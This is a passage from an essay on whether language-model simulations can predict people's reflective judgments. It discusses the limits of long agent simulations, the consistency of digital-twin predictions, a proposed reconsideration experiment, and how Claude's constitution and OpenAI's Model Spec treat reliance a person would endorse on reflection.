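*Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) lists two further limits of long simulations with systems of that generation. The agents' memory gets worse over time, and their behaviour may lose most of its initial variety. Today's models are far more capable, so these early reports don't establish how long a current simulation would stay coherent. But growing uniformity would be a particular problem when simulated motives negotiate. If the motives for security and adventure gradually became alike, they would agree easily, and the agreement would look like a successful compromise.

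Repeated runs of a simulation can give very consistent answers to short questions. In the personality test, scores from Park and colleagues' best simulations had a correlation of 0.86 with people's real scores. Correcting for inconsistency in both the people and the simulations raises this only to 0.88. The people's inconsistency accounts for nearly all of that increase, so repeated runs must have given almost the same scores.

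This doesn't mean that repeated deliberations would reach the same conclusion. As in the toy model of reflection, a long deliberation could magnify a tiny difference between two runs until they ended in opposite conclusions. Critics of the P4 also point out that small changes in a prompt, such as its politeness or word choice, can change a model's answer. Repeating one prompt would not reveal that problem, so a useful test would vary the wording and the order of the arguments, then let each deliberation run to its end.

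The twin studies and the tests of patient predictors compare predictions with what people say when asked, not with what the same people conclude after deliberating. A more direct test could reuse the retirement experiment with the Cornell students. A model would see a student's first choices, simulate the student reconsidering them, and predict the choices the student made several weeks later. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than assuming that the student changed nothing, or that they simply removed every contradiction. The hardest part would be predicting which of two conflicting choices a student gave up, because that depends on the student and not just on logic. Poor predictions over a few weeks would be a strong reason not to try simulating longer deliberation, though accurate ones would be only weak evidence that a model could simulate a thousand years of it.

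### Reliance that a person would endorse

Developers already ask deployed models to consider what people would think on reflection, though in a much more limited way. Askell and Carlsmith write in Claude's constitution that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can just provide it. If they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. Claude can also provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

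The constitution doesn't specify how long this imagined reflection should last or how Claude should simulate it. The constitution relies partly on widely shared standards, under which flattery, manipulation and isolating someone are harmful, and moralising is disrespectful. In most cases Claude only needs a modest prediction, such as whether this user would mind not learning to code, and the user can correct a wrong one in the next message. The research on digital twins suggests that such predictions will often be right for typical users but sometimes miss what is unusual about a particular user.

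In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI describes a related aim, that models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. Models should also try to understand the user's goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback. OpenAI adds elsewhere that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Under either company's approach, the person with the job would presumably get help with a resignation letter if they asked for it, perhaps along with a question about their savings.
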